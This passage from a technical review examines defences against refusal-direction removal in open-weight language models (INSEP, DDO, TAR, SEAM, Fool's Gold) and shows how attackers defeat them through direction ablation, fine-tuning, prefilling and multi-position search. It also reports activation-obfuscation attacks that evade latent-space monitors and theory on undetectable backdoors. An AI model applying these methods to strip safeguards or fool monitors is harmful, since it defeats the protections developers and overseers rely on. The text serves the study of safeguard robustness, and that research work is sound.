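An AUC of .584 is also a little higher than expected from the averages. If the readings were bell-shaped, a gap of 0.09 and a spread of 1.33 would give an AUC of about .52. The readings may be skewed, in which case ranking them can reveal differences that don't show up in the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about concept erasure in general. If four harmless prompts read 1, 1, 1 and −3 and four harmful ones all read 0, both groups average zero, but the harmless prompt reads higher in three quarters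 of the harmless–harmful pairs.

The distance between the group averages also fell by a factor of ten, from about 2.25 to 0.22. Brugere and colleagues report a fall of two orders of magnitude, but their figures, 5.06 and 0.05, are squared distances.

The remaining difference between harmful and harmless prompts is more than noise. The researchers estimated the direction repeatedly, using separate sets of 300 prompts per group. The estimates had an average cosine similarity of .99 on the undefended model and .78 to .82 on the defended one, depending on the depth of the layer. Unrelated directions in a stream this wide would have a similarity near zero. An attacker who re-estimates the direction therefore finds a weaker but still fairly reproducible one, so the defence works only if the model can refuse without using it.

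The attacker might also do better with prompts unlike those the defender trained on. The study's main attacks drew on largely the same public benchmarks as INSEP's training, but in a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues took the attacker's prompts from CatQA, which shares no prompts with the training pools. The AUC along the estimated direction rose to .65, so INSEP had hidden the difference between harmful and harmless prompts less completely when the prompts were unfamiliar. Yet removing the direction gave a harm score of only .033, compared with .489 on the undefended model. The study also scores harm on requests from CatQA, which if anything should have helped the attacker. The result is encouraging for INSEP, but it comes from one small model and one alternative corpus.

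### A direction that still separates the prompts

The difference in means ignores how widely activations vary. A whitened direction takes this into account:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

Here the two μ's are the groups' average activations, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little, and the result is the direction LDA finds.

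In the earlier bait example, the groups' means differed by 1 along a coordinate with a variance of 0.01 and by 3 along one with a variance of 4. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, whitening divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, giving (100, 0.75). This vector points almost exactly along the first coordinate, whereas the difference in means points mostly along the second.

The same disagreement is more extreme in the defended Llama-3.2-1B. The next table shows both directions at layer 8 as training continues well past the usual 150 steps.

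| Training step | AUC, difference in means | AUC, whitened direction | Gap along whitened direction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .999 | 1.000 | 18.63 |
| 25 | .912 | 1.000 | 10.71 |
| 50 | .794 | 1.000 | 7.99 |
| 100 | .596 | 1.000 | 6.14 |
| 150 | .584 | .998 | 4.67 |
| 900 | .520 | .996 | 2.68 |

Harmful and harmless prompts remained almost perfectly separable along the whitened direction even after six times the usual training. A non-linear classifier that compares each prompt with known examples also separated them, with an AUC of about .95 to .97 on raw activations and nearly 1 on whitened ones. INSEP hides the difference from averaging, but other methods still detect it easily in the same activations.

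A direction can separate harmful and harmless prompts well and still be of no use to an attacker, so Brugere and colleagues removed each of the two directions and measured the harm, keeping the layer, strength and prompts the same.

| Model | Direction removed | AUC along it | Harm after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Difference in means | .997 | .540 |
| Undefended | Whitened | 1.000 | .395 |
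| INSEP | Difference in means | .488 | .032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | .999 | .036 |

On the undefended model, removing the whitened direction raised harm from .08 to .395, so this attack can work. On the defended model, removing it was no more effective than removing the difference in means, even though the direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of .999. This is the clearest evidence in the study that INSEP broke the link between telling the prompts apart and refusing the harmful ones.

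### Does the whitened direction track content or refusal?

Brugere and colleagues conclude that the whitened direction reflects what a prompt is about and plays no part in the decision to refuse. They note that it already separates the prompts at the first layer of the undefended model, before the model can have computed whether to refuse.

Other work makes this plausible. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear readout to distinguish ten categories of harm from the activation at the last prompt token. The readout's average AUC was .903 at the network's first block and only moderately higher in deeper blocks. All the prompts were harmful, so the readout was detecting their subject matter, not whether they were harmful.

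Separation this early may not require the model to represent harm. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) cautions that harmful and harmless prompts often differ in vocabulary and come from different datasets, which could explain why a classifier separates them in early layers. INSEP's prompts also come from different datasets. The harmful ones are from safety benchmarks, and the harmless ones are from Alpaca, whose instructions cover quite different topics. A direction could therefore separate them almost perfectly by topic or phrasing.

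The claim that the whitened direction is unrelated to refusal holds better for the defended model than for the undefended one. Removing the direction from the undefended model raised harm from .08 to .395, which should not have happened if the direction had no part in refusal. The direction may overlap with another that refusal depends on, or refusal in the undefended model may depend on the information about content that the direction carries.

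The removal test also can't show that refusal has become independent of content, because removing the whitened direction may not delete the information measured along it. *LEACE* proves that a linear edit hides a concept only if it removes the difference in means, and the whitened direction generally isn't parallel to that difference. Suppose the groups' means differ by 0.05 and 0.10 along two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. The whitened direction is then proportional to (2, 1), and the groups are 7.1 standard deviations apart along it. After its removal, they are still 3.6 standard deviations apart along the perpendicular direction, (1, −2), which gives an AUC of about .995.

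The harm score of .036 shows that the defended model can refuse without that one direction. The model must still use some information about content to tell which requests to refuse. Prompts matched for topic and wording but differing in harm would give a better test. If the whitened direction failed to separate them, that would support the content explanation, but if it did separate them, the direction would have to represent something closer to a judgement of harm.

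### Where is refusal now?

Brugere and colleagues infer that refusal now depends on some structure that removing the estimated direction doesn't affect. They don't identify that structure, and they report no experiment that traces how the defended model arrives at a refusal.

AMRA sends the refusal signal along new directions, so it has to correct the matrices through which later layers read the stream. INSEP leaves those matrices frozen and changes only what the layers write, so its refusal signal probably takes a form that the original model's later layers could already use. That signal could follow another of the many refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found in ordinary models. Optimising a direction against the defended model's behaviour would be the obvious check, but Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try this.

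Projecting out the estimated direction may also leave part of the original signal. In the middle layers, separate estimates of the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78. If their errors are independent, each estimate has a similarity of about √0.78, or 0.88, with the true remaining difference. Projecting out one estimate then leaves nearly half the length of that difference (√(1 − 0.78), or about 0.47). The remainder would be small in absolute terms, but later layers could still use it if activations varied little in the remainder's direction.

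Alternatively, refusal may depend on several local signals that don't show up in one overall average. The self-organising-map attack, which removes several local directions, was the most harmful attack against INSEP on four of the eight models that Brugere and colleagues defended with it. But its average harm score was only .113, so those directions can't account for most of the refusals either.

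The signal could also lie at other tokens, because INSEP reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary models combine information from more than one position. When they left out the formatting tokens that follow a request, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen 2. Both models still refused most harmful requests, so the formatting tokens strengthen refusal but are not its only source. Attackers who search several token positions do more damage to INSEP than those who read only the last.

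Another possibility is that INSEP strengthened the push towards refusal in late layers, which could use information about harm that averaging no longer reveals. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) distinguishes adding information about harm to the stream from pushing the stream towards refusal, and finds that after chat training, the MLPs do more of this pushing in late layers. The published measurements of separability during training come from layer 8 of a small model, and nobody has yet repeated the late-layer analysis on a model defended with INSEP.

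If refusal has moved to a single other direction, an attacker who finds that direction could remove refusal with an edit as simple as the original attack. If refusal now depends on several layers and tokens, or on a non-linear combination of signals, there may be no single projection that removes it.

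## Does hiding the direction matter to an attacker who fine-tunes or holds the undefended model?

Hiding a direction can only hinder an attacker who has to estimate it from the defended model. An attacker who fine-tunes doesn't need an estimate, and one who holds the undefended model can estimate the direction from weights that the defence never changed.

### Why fine-tuning needs no estimate

To fine-tune the model, the attacker supplies harmful requests with compliant answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. It calculates the adjustments from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the likelihood of those answers. Any weight that contributes to a refusal makes the compliant answer less likely, so training changes that weight regardless of its layer or the direction it reads.

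Suppose that a model refuses with probability σ(v·h − t), where h is the activation, v is a well-hidden refusal direction and t is a threshold. Training on a compliant answer reduces

L = −ln[1 − σ(v·h − t)]

and the derivatives are

∂L/∂t = −σ(v·h − t)

∂L/∂h = σ(v·h − t) v

The first derivative is negative, so every training step raises the threshold t. If a harmful prompt's activation along v is 6 and t starts at 4, the model refuses with probability σ(2), or 0.88. Once t has risen to 8, the probability is σ(−2), or 0.12. The calculation doesn't use average activations, so a decoy that distorts them doesn't help. The second derivative points along v, so gradient descent can find directions that averages miss.

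### What 100 training steps did

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark but tested it separately on Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned the undefended model and seven defended versions for 100 steps, with three seeds each. Two of the seven defences are new here. ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) trains refusal to survive a simulated direction removal, and representation rerouting trains the model to move its activations on harmful requests away from their original directions. The table gives harm scores, where lower is safer.

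| Version | After fine-tuning | After the worst direction-removal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | .727 | .832 |
| INSEP | .717 | .146 |
| AMRA | .716 | .527 |
| Representation rerouting | .705 | .286 |
| Booster | .759 | .701 |
| ART | .762 | .049 |
| ReFAT | .769 | .637 |
| Latent adversarial training | .790 | .004 |

INSEP cut the harm from direction removal by more than four fifths, but the difference it made under fine-tuning, .010, is too small to count as protection. AMRA did no better, and four of the seven defences scored worse than no defence, including Booster, which its designers built to resist harmful fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training had the lowest score under direction removal only because the model refused everything, and fine-tuning made the same model the most compliant of the eight.

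The test covers one small model and one length of training. A hundred steps may have been enough to bring every version close to its maximum. If so, a defence that delayed the loss of refusal from step 10 to step 50 would look no better than one that did nothing. The result therefore doesn't rule out that INSEP slightly increases the amount of training an attacker needs, although nothing in its design gives a reason to expect this.

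Brugere and colleagues justify leaving fine-tuning out by noting that the defences score similarly against it, so it doesn't separate good defences from bad ones. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights still needs to know that all seven failed.

The other concealment studies offer no evidence to the contrary. Muhamed and colleagues exclude gradient-based fine-tuning from their threat model, Truong attacked AMRA only by removing directions, and Bait-and-Recover claims no protection against fine-tuning.

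### Defences built against fine-tuning

Other defences are designed to make refusal survive further training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined two of them, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) and SEAM (a "self-destructive" model).

TAR rehearses the attack. At each step, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful examples for a few steps and measures how strongly the result prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

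L = average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ L_retain

where L_TR is that measured preference. L_retain keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests accurate and its internal activations on them close to their original values.

SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Its main loss term is the cosine similarity between two gradients, one for the error on harmful answers (g_harm) and one for the error on ordinary answers (g_ordinary). Reducing this term makes the gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose g_harm is (1, 0) and g_ordinary is (−0.8, 0.6), which gives a similarity of −0.8. A step of size 0.1 that lowers the error on harmful answers by about 0.1 then raises the error on ordinary answers by about 0.08. An attacker who continues fine-tuning gets a model that complies with harmful requests but performs badly on everything else.

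TAR and SEAM both depend on the attacker taking gradient steps. Projecting out a direction requires none, so it triggers neither TAR's trained resistance nor SEAM's self-damage. Prefilling, in which the attacker supplies an agreeable opening for the model to continue, doesn't change the weights. Kuo and colleagues tested both attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

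| Benchmark | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
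| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in attack success from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from a 1-billion-parameter model with TAR. The "below 10%" figure is wrong for TAR on HarmBench, where the model already answered 29% of requests before any attack. In the larger model, direction removal accounted for nearly all of the increase, since prefilling alone raised attack success by at most ten percentage points against either safeguard. Prefilling mattered more in the 3-billion-parameter version with SEAM, where adding it to direction removal raised attack success on BeaverTails from 41% to 80%.

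The figures for direction removal favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version succeeded. When they chose a single version using separate prompts, the SEAM model still answered 58% of requests on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. With five versions, the HarmBench figure was 90%. Direction removal therefore defeats SEAM with a small search, but not always with a single edit.

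TAR seems to resist direction removal better, but its results are less consistent. The same full search has a 33% success rate on HarmBench in the first table and 77% in the second. TAR also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, while SEAM cut it to 63.0. This loss of general ability may also make the TAR model worse at producing the harmful answers that the judge counts.

### Combining the two kinds of defence

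INSEP resists direction removal but not fine-tuning, while SEAM and TAR are designed to resist fine-tuning but leave a direction that an attacker can remove. Kuo and colleagues attribute this weakness in SEAM and TAR to the model having learned much of the harmful knowledge before its safety training, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals.

TAR and SEAM aren't secure against fine-tuning either. Kuo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simple variations in the training got past both. They also tested a combination of TAR and ART. These are the success rates on BeaverTails for Llama 3.1 8B, with the higher of the two repeated in the last column:

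| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Direction removal | Attacker's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

An attacker can choose which attack to use, so the last column matters most. Combining the methods lowered that figure further than either did alone, but the attacker still got answers to two thirds of harmful requests. TAR's own result under direction removal also varied widely, from 26% in the first table to 83% here, on the same benchmark and base model. How well it resists direction removal may depend heavily on the details of its training.

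ART hardens refusal without hiding the direction, so this result doesn't show how TAR would combine with concealment. DDO looks the easiest to add because it edits only a few neurons in a finished model. INSEP would be riskier because it trains the model further. TAR's protection depends on how the weights respond to further training, so INSEP could weaken it even if the model's ordinary behaviour stayed the same.

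### When the undefended checkpoint is available

Truong excludes attackers who have an undefended copy and could abliterate that instead, as do Muhamed and colleagues. In the earlier made-up example, a simple edit was worth 0.83 to the attacker on the undefended model, and a longer attack was worth 0.40 on the defended one. An attacker with both copies would choose the simple edit, so the defence doesn't reduce what they can gain.

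For models that are already public, concealment therefore comes too late, even if the developer replaces the files on the download page.

A hosting platform that hardens community-made models, as Muhamed and colleagues suggest, is in a slightly better position if no undefended copy exists elsewhere. But many community models are fine-tuned versions of public ones. An attacker who can't get the undefended community version can abliterate the public model it came from, and loses only what the fine-tuning added. The platform would also be altering other people's work, and an uploader might reasonably object even to the small loss of general ability that DDO causes.

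Concealment has its best chance in a first release, when the developer hardens the model before anyone outside has the weights. The developer must then keep every undefended version private, including checkpoints saved during training. Publishing the pretrained model that the chat version was built from would also help attackers. It has had no refusal training, so they would have few refusals to remove, although they would have to train it to follow instructions.

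Even if the direction stays completely hidden, an attacker can use another developer's undefended model if it is nearly as capable. Hiding the direction therefore helps most when a release is well ahead of other open models, and it helps less as undefended models catch up.

### Giving the attacker flawed answers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. It trains models to refuse as usual when unmodified, but to give fluent answers with critical errors once someone has removed their safeguards. This misleads the attacker about the hazardous information they wanted, rather than about which direction to remove, as DDO does. The answers don't all have to be wrong, because if many are and nothing marks which ones, an attacker has to check every answer before acting on it.

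The training program simulates direction removal while it adjusts the weights. Its first stage minimises

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 L_KL

L_decoy is low when the model with its refusal direction removed produces the prepared flawed answers. L_refuse preserves the unmodified model's refusals, and L_KL keeps its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. In the second stage, the program samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

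Russinovich used a harmless marker phrase to test whether a model can learn behaviour triggered by the attack. After training to produce the phrase under simulated attack, Qwen3-14B produced it in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% after. With ordinary training and the same constraints on the unmodified model, it produced the phrase in 78.31% of responses before the attack and 0.14% after.

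Seven of the eight models Russinovich trained on hazardous requests met his preset criteria. After an attack, 51% to 90% of their answers to new requests had a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail as written. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after an attack. The effect looks real, but its size is uncertain, because a language model judged the answers and the gains fell to roughly half when he recalibrated them to a human expert's verdicts.

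Fine-tuning doesn't automatically undo this defence, because a model can learn to comply without learning to answer correctly. Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward a defended Qwen3-14B for complying, whether or not its answers were correct. The model stopped refusing, but 53% to 65% of its answers still had fatal flaws, compared with 7% to 8% for an undefended model trained the same way.

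He also tried to repair an attacked model by fine-tuning it on correct answers to harmless questions. The share of answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 42% as the answers became vaguer, but the share of critical details that were correct stayed at about 16%, compared with 52% in the undefended model without this fine-tuning.

Training on another model's hazardous answers worked much better. It cut the share of responses with fatal flaws to 29.5% and raised the share of correct details to 38%. An undefended model given the same training also reached 38%, so the training data seems to have supplied most of the correct details. An attacker with a source of such answers has less need of the defended model.

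Attackers can also compare many answers to the same request. By combining 64 answers per request, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 test requests (8.3%) on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 (62.5%) on Qwen3.5-27B. The samples are small, but the gap is wide enough to show that a high rate of flawed answers doesn't guarantee protection against repeated sampling.

An attacker with white-box access can also look for the flaws in the model's activations. On Qwen3-14B, a linear classifier separated flawed answers from the rest with an AUC of .969. Filtering with the classifier kept only 12.5% of the answers, and it couldn't supply correct details that the model had never produced. Even when Russinovich combined the classifier with repeated sampling, he recovered complete procedures for at most 13.6% of requests.

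He adds that users of re-shared copies lack the access needed for this filtering, which is true of people who use an edited model through someone else's server. People who download the weights could inspect the activations, but they would need the right software and, for the most accurate classifier, a set of answers labelled as flawed or sound. With enough labels, a classifier that read only the text reached .927, so a lack of labels may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of access to the activations.

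Fool's Gold has the same weakness as concealment when a clean copy is public, so Russinovich proposes it only for first releases. It also does nothing against prompts that get the model to answer without modifying it. In a test of such prompts, 18.6% of answers had fatal flaws, about the same as the original model's 20.0%.

The defence could mislead people who download an edited copy without knowing that its answers are unreliable. A procedure that fails can also be more dangerous than one that works. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs could increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. He has released no defended checkpoint and says any release would need a warning to downstream users.

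## Is there a reason in principle why a direction can or cannot stay hidden?

The experiments so far tested particular defences against particular attacks. The more general argument that concealment is impossible has true premises but is invalid. A model that refuses only harmful requests must somehow tell them apart from harmless ones, and an attacker who holds the weights can observe every step of that computation. It doesn't follow that the attacker can always find what refusal depends on and remove it.

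### What selective refusal implies

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Its refusals then work as a classifier of harmful requests. On an even mix of the two, that classifier is wrong only 3.5% of the time (half of 5% plus half of 2%).

The model's activations must contain the information used for this classification. Each layer computes its output from the activations it receives, so two prompts with identical activations at every token of one layer would give the same probabilities for the first token of the response. If the model starts to refuse one prompt and answer the other, their activations must therefore differ at every layer. An attacker learns very little from this alone, because the prompts' different words already make the activations differ at the first layer.

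A theorem about backdoors supports a stronger claim. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors installed by training on examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If the training works, the model has learned the rule from those labels. Anyone who knows the training method can run it again on as many labelled examples and learn the rule too. Kaneko assumes the method is public, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. This approach would fail for a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, but nobody could have installed such a rule through examples.

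Kaneko tested the theorem on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the success rates of the backdoor and of reconstructing it rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

Refusal training has much the same form, since developers show the model which prompts to refuse and which to answer. An attacker can run the model to collect labels and learn from them which prompts it refuses. But Kaneko limits the theorem to reconstructing the rule and treats removing the behaviour as a different problem. A copy of the rule doesn't show which weights produce the refusals. A developer can also rearrange those weights without using labelled examples, as DDO does when it overwrites neurons.

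### Detecting, locating and removing

To edit refusal out of a model, an attacker has to detect information that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, locate the part that causes refusal, and remove that part without damaging the model's answers. A model that refuses selectively must contain this information, but that doesn't guarantee that an attacker can complete any of the three steps.

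In a made-up example, a model reads two coordinates and answers only if their product is below −0.5:

| Prompt | Activation | Product | Product after removing the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful 2 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless 1 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |

Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and no single direction separates them. The product of the two coordinates separates them perfectly, so an attacker who tries a non-linear classifier will detect the difference. Projecting out the first coordinate doesn't remove the refusals, because every product becomes zero and the model refuses everything. The attacker would have to work out the rule and change its threshold, for example from −0.5 to 2, after which the model would answer all four prompts. This edit avoids side effects only if the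 weights that set the threshold do nothing else.

INSEP shows the same gap in a real model. The whitened direction still separated the prompts, but removing it left refusal intact. Brugere and colleagues conclude that the remaining separation limits how well someone can detect the difference, not how well an attack can work.

Whether an attacker can locate the refusal direction also depends on how many token positions they search. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker search the last five positions in Llama-3.2-1B, instead of only the one that INSEP disguises, the worst-case harm score was .328, compared with .795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP to cover all five positions lowered the score to .133, but took 500 steps instead of 150. A defender can therefore disguise more positions, but has to choose them before release and train for longer to cover them.

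### Activations can change while behaviour stays the same

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that refusing or complying often doesn't require one particular pattern of activations, which weakens the general argument. They studied monitors that read a model's activations to catch harmful behaviour. Against classifiers trained to recognise harmfulness, their attacks could often reduce the share of harmful cases caught from 100% to 0% while still getting the model to comply 90% of the time. Other kinds of monitor also failed. They retrained one monitor on the activations it had missed, and after more than 70 rounds they could still find new ones it missed.

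This flexibility has limits. When the model had to write SQL database queries without alerting a monitor, it still produced SQL but made more mistakes. Bailey and colleagues also looked for activations almost perpendicular to the natural ones that would preserve the model's behaviour, and didn't find any.

The results make INSEP's goal more plausible, since a network can apparently keep a behaviour while losing the pattern that a given detector relies on. But in these experiments the hiding side evaded a known monitor 70 times in a row by moving last and adapting to each new one. With an open-weight release, the developer fixes the weights once, and attackers can then try one estimator after another on them. The experiments don't show that a developer could build one model that evades every monitor someone might later design.

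### The precedent of obfuscated gradients

Research on image classifiers shows what can happen when a defence spoils the signal attackers normally use. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the image.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. Some used operations with no meaningful derivative, some added randomness, and others used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Altered images could still fool the classifiers. Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable gradient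 by approximating it, averaging over the randomness or reformulating the search. Six of the seven defences then failed completely, with accuracy between 0% and 9%, and the seventh failed partially, with accuracy of 55%.

The other two defences used adversarial training, which simulates the attack while the model learns:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ; θ) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, x is an image and δ is a change to the image within a fixed size limit. The inner step finds the most damaging change, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. One of these defences kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and its original claims held up, while the other kept 15%.

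Like the seven failed defences, concealment spoils the estimate behind the standard attack but leaves the model able to answer harmful requests. In one respect it hides even less than they did, because it distorts averages of activations but still lets an attacker compute the gradient of refusal with respect to any activation or weight. The 2018 defences were designed mainly to block attacks that use gradients, but no one has tested such attacks on INSEP.

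Abliteration is also harder than fooling an image classifier. An attacker can tailor the alteration to each image, but abliteration needs one edit that works on most harmful prompts and preserves the answers to other prompts, so a good gradient may not be enough.

DDO and INSEP partly resemble adversarial training because they recompute the attacker's estimate during training, which is a reason to expect them to work better than a fixed disguise. But Athalye and colleagues note that training against one measure of alteration gives only limited protection under other measures. A defence that simulates only a difference-in-means estimate may likewise give limited protection against other estimators.

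The 2018 study also lists five warning signs of a misleading test, one of which is that a stronger attack does worse than a weaker one. Similarly, in one set of DDO results, removing a second direction lowered attack success, even though an attacker allowed to remove two directions could choose to remove just one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the five signs miss some cases, so a defence that shows none of them may still have been poorly tested.

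### What cryptography can hide

Cryptography gives the clearest examples of things that stay hidden from someone who can read every weight. In this work the roles are reversed, and a dishonest developer hides a backdoor from the user. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with the full weights. They proved that such backdoors can be planted in two simple kinds of network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to models that the developer scrambles with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of rewriting a program so that its code reveals little about how it works.

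| Type of model | Assumption | What someone with the weights cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, with a signature check added | One-way functions exist | Find an input that triggers the backdoor |
| One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard | Tell whether there is a backdoor |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU features | Sparse principal component analysis is hard | Tell whether there is a backdoor |
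| Neural network obfuscated after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Tell whether there is a backdoor, or make new triggers from old ones |

The signature check works on any classifier but is the weakest result. The developer adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and overrides the classifier's output when it finds one. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the component, so someone reading the weights may well be able to find and remove it, even though they could not produce an input that triggers it.

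In the cosine network, nothing stands out. Its output is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where training sets only the weights wᵢ, and the gᵢ and bᵢ are random. The dishonest developer follows the prescribed training exactly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every term inside the cosines by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every feature changes sign, and so does the classification. Telling these random numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems on which much of modern cryptography relies.

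These networks are far simpler than a language model, in which developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Draguns and colleagues (2024) worked on cryptographic circuits in transformers, and Kaneko describes their construction as writing the hidden rule directly into the weights, which is why the theorem about labelled examples doesn't apply to it.

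Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, show most directly why being able to read every step isn't enough. Their defender holds the whole model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The backdoored model may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs. With unlimited computing, the defender can succeed with a probability of about

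1 − (constant) × V × ε

where V, the VC dimension, measures how complex the possible models are. The defender can therefore recognise a sufficiently rare trigger almost every time. With realistic limits on computing, no defender can do this for every model that a reasonably sized circuit could represent, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold and indistinguishability obfuscation exists. The weights contain enough information to recognise the trigger, but extracting it would take infeasibly long.

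No comparable proof covers AMRA, Bait-and-Recover, DDO or INSEP. DDO's theorem covers only one fixed estimate, not every efficient method.

### Why refusal is harder to hide than a rare trigger

An undetectable backdoor must affect almost no ordinary inputs, or a drop in accuracy would reveal it. If one prompt in a billion contained the trigger, someone who ran 600 prompts would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. But an attacker studying refusal can run 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, and a well-trained model will refuse nearly all the harmful prompts.

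The designer of a backdoor can also keep the key secret. Refusal has to work without a key whenever a stranger types a harmful request, so anyone with the weights can trigger it as often as they like and record the model's activations. In the cosine network, one original input and its backdoored version are enough to recover the key by subtraction, because the backdoored input is the original plus the key. A difference in means also uses subtraction, but with averages instead of a single pair.

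The theorems are also about a different problem, hiding whether a backdoor exists. Everyone already knows that a chat model refuses harmful requests, so a developer who wants to conceal the refusal direction has to hide the cause of behaviour that attackers can see. Proofs about rare triggers therefore show that reading the weights doesn't always reveal a mechanism, but they don't show that a mechanism used as often as refusal can stay hidden.

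### Undetectable does not mean unremovable

A hidden mechanism can still be removed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a way to neutralise backdoors without knowing whether any exist, by averaging the model's outputs over slightly altered versions of an input. The method fails if the trigger changes the input by more than the averaging covers.

They also show that a developer can make a network resist removal by ordinary gradient descent, a common method. The developer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every training objective. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged. However, the construction relies on redundancy that corrects a change to any single weight. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites several weights at once, so the construction doesn't make refusal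 permanent.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see. Their starting point is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking P for x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes

P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

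With n = 100, x = 30, y = 50 and u = 17, the three steps give 47, 33 and 80. All three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes errors rare. If someone had planted a wrong answer for 30 + 50, the user would almost never ask P to add those two numbers and wouldn't need to know about the error.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the method works when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Answers to open-ended requests have no obvious structure of this kind, so the method doesn't apply to language models. An attacker can still remove refusal without locating it, by fine-tuning the model.

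### Could obfuscation protect refusal itself?

Indistinguishability obfuscation could, in theory, let refusal survive an attacker who has the weights. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated copy came from. Suppose that model M has harmful knowledge but always refuses to reveal it, and that another model of the same size, M′, gives identical responses without having the knowledge. An attacker who could efficiently extract harmful answers from the obfuscated M could tell it from the obfuscated M′, which has none to extract. The guarantee therefore rules out efficient extraction, whatever edits the attacker tries.

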